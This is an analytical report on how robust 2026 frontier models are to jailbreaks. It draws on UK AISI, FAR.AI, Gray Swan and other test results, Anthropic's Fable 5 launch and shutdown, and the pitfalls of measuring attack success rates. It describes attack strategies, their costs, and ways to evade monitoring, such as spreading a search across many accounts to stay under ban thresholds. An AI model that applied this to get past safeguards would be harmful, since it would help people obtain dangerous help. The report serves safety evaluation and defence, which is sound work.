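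Suppose an attacker's search takes 660,000 queries, and the service blocks half of them and closes an account after 1,000 blocked requests. The attacker would need 330 accounts. A well-funded group could manage that, but running the accounts takes more organisation than buying a few hundred dollars of queries, and the accounts may resemble each other enough for the developer to link them.

UK AISI ran its search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it expects that they would have closed ordinary accounts after repeated flags. It therefore recommends monitoring across many interactions and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. The attack also took more work than its financial cost suggests. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Both companies have since built specific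 countermeasures.

UK AISI identifies the Anthropic system it attacked by citing the first version's record in the public test, and it reports no separate result for the newer two-stage design. Its finding is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that human testers have found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design.

Monitoring works best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A finished universal jailbreak may need only a few queries per question, and whoever found it can give it to someone whose account has no history of blocked requests. Developers then have to recognise the jailbreak itself, which is easier if they have kept records of the search that produced it.

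Partly for this reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including from business customers. It says it uses the data only for safety, doesn't train models on it and logs every time a person looks at it. The company admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to connect conversations by high-risk users, and Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

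Developers use access restrictions for requests that a classifier cannot sort by content. A security professional and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, so the developer needs to know who is asking. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to the public, and as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved organisations.

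### What developers disclose about the layers

The robustness evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic publish is not directly comparable. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card measure the main model without its classifiers, while most of Anthropic's robustness claims at the launch of Fable 5 are about the model with its classifiers running.

Testing the whole system can miss a weak layer behind a strong one, while testing the model alone doesn't show what a customer could obtain. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to do both. SecureBio, an independent group that works on biological risks, received several versions of the model on October 26, about three weeks before release. The versions had the same weights but different safeguards.

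On a benchmark of requests for help evading screening, an early version of the model with its biological classifiers off rarely refused. Comparable test versions of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

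The classifiers compensated for the problem, so an ordinary user would never have noticed it. But anyone who got past them would have faced a model with little resistance of its own on this task. The episode shows that a newer model can lose a protection its predecessor had, so developers have to repeat these tests for each release.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. The company considered models of this class good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to cause serious damage if misused. It justified the public release largely by pointing to new classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

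When one of these classifiers detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. A false alarm is therefore less annoying than it would be if it led to a refusal. Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

The evidence for the safeguards was as follows:

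- An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.
- Outside testing organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.
- In one partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of a set of harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

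The last of these is only a static test. UK AISI's partial progress is probably the most informative result, because it came from skilled attackers with little time. Anthropic did not promise more than this evidence supported. It wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely.

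Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted screenshots on several sensitive topics. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic added that the separate classifiers stay in place even when a user persuades the model to continue after a refusal.

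The two sides were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". If the model gave help that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, that was a jailbreak of the model, even though the classifiers still worked. Anthropic uses the word only for attacks that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The screenshots apparently didn't meet that standard, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of which model wrote which answer, because only the company has the logs.

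### Export controls and the shutdown

A second report had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report.

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

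Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

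Anthropic gave a more detailed account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested other models on the findings in the Amazon report, and several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart, and it called the behaviour a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

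That description does not entirely fit Anthropic's own rules. In a later explanation of its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So at least one output in the Amazon report seems to fall into a category that the safeguards were supposed to stop. The most plausible reading of the evidence Anthropic has published is that the safeguards failed, but that an attacker would have gained nothing new.

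Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the finding was minor, though outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison with other models. A bypass of Fable's safeguards doesn't fully explain the directive's scope, because the directive also covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic had already lifted that version's cybersecurity safeguards for approved users.

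### A new classifier and a wider margin

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That shows only that Anthropic closed this particular gap. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

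The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked some probably harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin, and at launch it was much larger than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may therefore get a request inside the margin past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor.

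A wide margin can block many harmless requests, because these vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million requests are harmful. One classifier setting catches 90 of them and blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500. A more cautious setting catches 99 but blocks 2% of the harmless requests, or about 20,000. For each additional harmful request it catches, the cautious setting blocks more than 2,000 additional harmless ones. A developer might therefore accept it only for harms it considers severe.

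Within days of the launch, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said that the filters "appear quite sensitive" and could be frustrating, though it considered Anthropic consistent in using them. Anthropic had at first blocked almost everything in biology, including everyday health questions, so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier.

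Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company narrowed that block. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

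The improvement suggests that over-refusal comes partly from imprecise rules, which a developer can fix without giving up much protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no before-and-after figure for jailbreaks, so it is less clear how much the change reduced protection.

For Fable 5.1, a later and more capable version, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, but it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifiers still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

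## How often, and at what cost, are current frontier models still broken?

Much of the evidence on how well Claude Fable 5 and Astra resist attack comes from the companies that sell them. Outside groups have also tested frontier models. UK AISI has broken every system it has reported testing, while the research non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding a universal jailbreak. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups attacked in different ways and counted different things.

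### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. To test safeguards, the institute's staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. They found one for every system they tested.

An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system on requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. A second system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI puts the difference at about 40-fold and expects a novice to need far longer.

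The 40-fold comparison covers only two systems, and UK AISI doesn't say which developers made them. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025), reports that among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If the two systems came from different developers, part of the gap between them may be due to that difference rather than to progress over time.

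Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". They depend on the attacker as well as the target, and the red team has developed more sophisticated attacks as defences improved. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 may therefore have stronger defences than one that took seven hours a year earlier.

In a newer result from May 2026, the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is close to the 2025 figure for biology, which was then among the best-defended areas, so strong safeguards may have spread to cybersecurity. But the article doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal, so the two times may not be comparable.

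### A price for each model

FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) split known jailbreaks into 67 components that a program can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They ran these attacks through the developers' ordinary APIs in two rounds, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026. The second round included Fable 5, which Anthropic had relaunched with an additional classifier.

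The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

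| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers in 15 of the 360 attempts. The other three models in the table gave two harmful answers between them.

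Timm and colleagues say that expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search, from only half as many attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone who already knows which components tend to work would need to do very little searching.

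The $58 is the total spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, so the paper also estimates the cost of testing attacks one at a time until one proves reliable, counting near-identical jailbreaks as a single discovery. This second estimate is $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, so cost would deter almost nobody by either method. The second estimate excludes biology, where random search found no jailbreaks.

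FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further than the paper by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for biology on that model. The announcement also names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the second estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. The choice of method changes the ranking of domains but not of models.

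### Where the $14,000 comes from

Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean that none exist. Suppose a share p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000p)

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row falls to 5% when 1000p is about 3, or p is about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most 0.3%, a result known as the rule of three. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 1/0.003, or about 333, attempts on average to succeed. Timm and colleagues put the cost of that search at $14,200, or about $43 per attempt.

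The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If p were exactly 0.3%, about one attacker in seven would succeed within 50 attempts, which would cost roughly $2,100.

The exact figure may also be unreliable. The paper gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which no attack succeeded, including biology on Grok 4.5, although developers charge different prices. It also gives the same figure whether the attacker first screens each attack on eight requests or always runs the full reliability test of 103. By the paper's own formula, screening should make an unsuccessful search up to 13 times cheaper. The bound is safer to read as "thousands of dollars" than as an estimate for any particular model.

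Most importantly, the bound covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out every method that revises a prompt in response to the target, because running these methods for so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The expense is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who needs only one universal jailbreak. UK AISI's automated search, described in the previous section, found one for an earlier Anthropic system with about $330 worth of queries.

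GPT-5.6 appears to have similar limits. After discussing UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's July 2026 system card, the security company Penligent concludes that such models remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but that the public evidence does not show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could reproduce those attacks. Although this is a vendor's reading of OpenAI's document, it fits the pattern of a model that resists ready-made attacks but can still be broken by experts.

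FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards around the same kind of static attack. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop all known or easily discovered versions of these attacks from reliably getting operational help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it. Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because other companies already use the necessary defences in their products, and a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

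### One harmful answer at a time

An attacker who wants the answer to a single question doesn't need a universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models against attacks with this easier goal. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

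The table gives success rates in per cent. "Answered" counts only the attempts that drew some reply from the model.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search (TAP), all attempts | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Adaptive search (TAP), answered | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| One persuasive rewording, all attempts | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| One persuasive rewording, answered | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
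| Static obfuscation, all attempts | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |

Across the first two methods, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came mostly from not replying. That helps explain the result, but an empty reply still gives an attacker nothing, so the rates over all attempts better indicate how much harmful help a user could get. The rates over only the attempts that got a reply also compare different sets of requests, because each model's safeguards determined which attempts those were.

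Static obfuscation, which disguises a request in a fixed way, almost never worked. Nearly 47,000 attempts on each model produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. FAR.AI also failed to break these two models with static attacks. Such attacks can still work on other frontier models, since FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with nothing else.

The adaptive search ran for only three rounds and kept at most four prompts per round. On both Fable models, just over half of the successes came in the first round. Franco infers that further rounds would add little, but three rounds are too few to establish that. Franco also calls the attacks cheap without giving a price. Even if one search costs little, repeating it for thousands of requests is expensive, and Franco had to abandon a PAIR campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

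**A newer model can be easier to jailbreak.** Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the increase. The change of attacker can't easily explain why adaptive search's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco trusts the direction of the overall change more than its size, and has not rerun Fable 5 with the new attacker.

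The three models also fail on different subjects. Attacks that combined adaptive search and persuasion succeeded on 21.9% of requests to Opus 4.8 about developing software exploits, but none succeeded on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, failing on 21.7% of requests.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some answers that Franco attributes to Fable 5 could therefore have come from the older model. The exploit results suggest that this didn't happen often with cybersecurity requests, because Fable 5 should then have shared some of Opus 4.8's weakness there, and it didn't.

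Franco's 5% for Fable 5 is compatible with FAR.AI's zero. Each of Franco's searches tailored a prompt to one request, while FAR.AI needed a single technique to work on most requests in a domain. Many of Franco's requests also concern harms, such as misinformation, that Anthropic's strictest classifiers were not built to block.

### The newest models

The best independent figures for models released in November 2026 come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models, and draws on their attacks for its own private tests. The table shows the percentage chance that one attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons.

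| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are only a rough guide, and a jailbreak that works on one request is far less useful than a universal one.

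Biology was the weaker of the two domains on all three models, the reverse of what FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan used different models, requests and attacks, so the two results don't show that protection against biological misuse has got worse.

In Gray Swan's latest contest, held from November 16 to 27, more than 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so the average rate is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. Some messages were probably early steps in longer attacks, which would lower the rate per message.

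### Why the results differ by developer and domain

FAR.AI's tests of plain requests, with no jailbreak, give some idea of where each developer has put its safeguards. The table shows the percentage of requests that the service blocked before the model generated anything, averaged over the two sets of requests tested.

| Type of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
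| Biological | 82 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Chemical | 39 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| Explosives | 0 | 0 | 8 | 100 |

All four services blocked most biological requests, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of them. In cyber, two services blocked most requests and two blocked none, and random search found universal jailbreaks only on the two that blocked none.

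Defences other than blocking requests in advance also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through nearly all the chemical requests, yet no chemical jailbreak was universal, so the model's own refusals or checks on its output must have stopped the attacks. Grok 4.5's service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests but still had universal chemical jailbreaks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber result probably comes more from the safeguards around the model than from the model itself, which refused only 59% of requests on its own in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI says it added classifiers that check GPT-5.6's internal activations for signs of cyber abuse and improved coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated attackers.

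Biology has had the most attention, and it may also be easier to protect because, as UK AISI points out, a developer can block a category more freely when it has few harmless uses. Classifiers built for one category may do nothing for another. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. This explains how a company can report strong safeguards while users post successful jailbreaks within days of a launch.

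Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models and found attack success rates from 2% to 65% for single messages and from 8% to 88% for conversations in which the attacker kept trying. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2% for single messages to 11.2% for conversations, and the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. Settings within a single model can matter too. In the conversation test, the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that doesn't explain such large differences between models.

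These figures can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its biology refusal test change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards.

### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models are much harder to defend than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals and switch off any classifier that comes with it. The developer can't patch copies already downloaded. In UK AISI's tests, testers broke open-weight models about as quickly as the less well-defended closed models.

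The studies above relied on this weakness. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, to write harmful requests and sample answers. They also used open models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. Franco's attackers were open Qwen models with their refusals removed.

UK AISI says one promising approach is to remove certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. The evidence is early, and it is unclear how well developers can do this without also removing useful knowledge.

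Weak safeguards on open models limit what strong safeguards on closed ones can achieve. UK AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Safeguards on the best closed model can keep a new dangerous ability out of most people's hands for about that long, which gives governments and others time to prepare. F5, which sells security products, reported in August 2026 that open models were catching up in capability but not in security (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*). If so, the time to prepare is getting shorter.

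### Does effort matter more than capability?

UK AISI argues that safeguards have improved mainly because companies worked on them, not because models became more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

The R² of 0.097 doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship between a model's capability and its robustness. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and Davies confirms that more capable models did slightly better. The data appear to come from a spring 2025 contest in which, according to Gray Swan (2025), people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65.

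Differences within one model are more convincing. The model that took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other subjects was equally intelligent in both tests. Biology may be easier to defend, which would explain part of the gap, but the rest must come from what the developer chose to protect. Franco's results support this, since Fable 5.1 became more robust on child safety and less robust overall.

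Larger models aren't necessarily harder to break either. F5's undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank the small Claude Haiku 5.5 second, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 5. A developer can evidently improve its position within a few model releases. Grok 4.5 entered F5's ranking at the bottom in August, but Grok 4.7 High is third in the undated ranking.

Capability still has some effect. Cisco's result for Grok 4.1 Fast suggests that reasoning about a request can help a model resist attacks. But capability can also help the attacker. UK AISI gives the example of a model that can read a language or encoding its weaker monitor cannot. These effects may partly cancel out, which would produce a weak overall correlation even if each were large.

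None of these sources measures effort, such as money or staff, directly, and UK AISI infers it from the defences companies added. Even so, effort explains more of the evidence than capability does, especially the differences between domains. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed these defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July. Other developers may need less time because they can copy the published methods, but attackers will also have had another year to practise.

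## How far can a reported attack success rate be trusted?

A jailbreak reported to work on 65% of harmful requests may be no stronger than one reported to work on 40%, if its testers counted successes more generously. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens such claims to a medical trial in which more patients survive on a new treatment than on the old one. If doctors followed the patients on the new treatment for two years and the others for three, the difference in survival would not show that the new treatment was better, even with a million patients.

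An attack success rate (ASR) can be treated as an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker wants answered, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts they get. Two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of probability and both estimates are accurate. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions.

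### What the judge counts as a success

The simplest automatic judge searches each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success. An answer that rambles, changes the subject or refuses in different words counts as a jailbreak. Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the phrase check and with GPT-4o, which read the answers. The attack success rate was 93.3% under the phrase check and 62.6% under GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was right, at least about a third of the phrase check's successes were false. The gap on Llama-3.2-1B was almost as large. On GPT-OSS-20B the phrase check was useless, because that model rarely uses the stock phrases in its reasoning.

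A phrase check can also fail for trivial reasons. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open models. By their phrase check, the ASR was 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gap arose because the list of phrases contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B had written at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones. Counting those 49 as refusals lowers its rate to 21.2%. A second judge, the language model Phi-4, put the ASR at 17.2% for Llama-3-8B and 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, a difference well within chance. Changing the judge moved Llama-3.1-8B from the easiest of the seven models to jailbreak to the second hardest.

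Even when a judge model reads the answers, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as harmful. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, the judge, Phi-4, labelled each answer harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Across all seven models tested, the ASR was 29.1% if partly harmful answers counted and 2.6% if they didn't. Niloy and Rahaman chose the broader definition after seeing the results. They warn that nobody has yet properly validated Phi-4's labels, and that a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models, so some of the answers it judged were its own.

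Other studies disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, reports that attack success rates for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B differed by about 30% between two newly released judges. It also compared two judges with human readers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged many harmless answers. GPT-4.1-mini flagged fewer of them, but its verdicts matched the readers' less often overall.

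*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found much closer agreement. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each graded about 3,150 answers in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 13.3% unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 15.2% unsafe. In a sample of 300 answers, human graders labelled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150. These judges would have produced similar ASRs, although similar totals can hide disagreements over individual answers.

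The 3,150 answers all came from Llama-3-8B, which may partly explain the agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how model judges perform when the attack, the target model or the set of requests changes, and concludes that they do not measure adversarial robustness reliably. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may do worse on the strange ones that attacks produce. The paper also cites evidence that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong, which judges wrongly count as successful attacks.

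General research on judges also suggests that researchers need to validate a judge on the specific task they use it for. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks, none of them specific to jailbreaks. Some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. Many gave the same verdict when asked again but had a severe position bias, meaning the verdict depended on the order in which they saw the answers. Getting the same verdict twice therefore doesn't show that it is right.

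The effect of judge errors depends on how robust the target is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests, and the judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and, wrongly, a share f of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly flags 3% of failed ones (f). On a weak model with a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate is 55.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. On a strong model with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the reported successes are false. Human checking is therefore more important for low rates on frontier models than for high rates on old ones.

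If two models have the same s and the same f, and s is larger than f, the judge will still rank the models correctly on average. The apostrophe error reversed a ranking because it raised f for some models much more than for others.

### How much 40 requests can show

MixAT's ASR of 15% came from only 40 requests. The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent requests is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

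which here is 5.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples, or from 6% to 30% by a more cautious one. Since n is under the square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many requests.

Even if an attack succeeds on none of 40 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, by the rule of three.

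Comparing two models takes even more requests. A researcher needs about 680 requests per model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 10% from one of 15% at the usual 5% significance level. HarmBench has only 410 in its test set. Sending the same requests to both models reduces the number needed, because some requests are hard for every attack and others are easy. But many published differences between defences are still too small to detect reliably with the number of requests used.

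When Niloy and Rahaman paraphrased each prompt before giving it to Mistral-7B, the measured ASR rose from 50% to 60%, or from ten successes in 20 to 12. Even if paraphrasing had no effect, two runs with independent results would differ by at least that much more than half the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence cut successes from nine to one, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, they scored these runs with the faulty phrase check, so even that result is provisional.

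Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with systematic errors, which don't shrink as the sample grows. With 10,000 requests, the apostrophe error would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong success rate. The intervals also assume that the test requests represent what attackers want, but results from 40 requests about malware are weak evidence of how a model would respond to requests about chemical weapons.

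### One try or many

An attacker can usually try again, and a 1% chance of success per independent attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts. Papers can therefore report very different ASRs for the same model, depending on how many attempts they count. Suppose every attempt on every request has an independent 5% chance of success. With one attempt per request, the ASR is 5%. With ten attempts, counting only the best answer, it is 40%. With four such attacks of ten attempts each, counting a request as broken when any attack succeeds, the at-least-one ASR is 87%.

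Nobody can reliably convert an average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt into an ASR after many attempts, because requests differ in difficulty. An average of 1% per attempt could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, in which case 100 attempts break about 63% of requests. It could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, in which case the ASR is still 1% after 100 attempts. A researcher needs the success rate for each request to tell these cases apart.

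Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to 100 harmful requests from a set called MaliciousInstruct at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The average success rate of a single answer barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied as the temperature rose. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so further attempts don't help. At a higher temperature, a request that usually fails may occasionally work, so an attacker benefits from keeping the best of many answers. One attack may therefore appear better than another because it used more samples.

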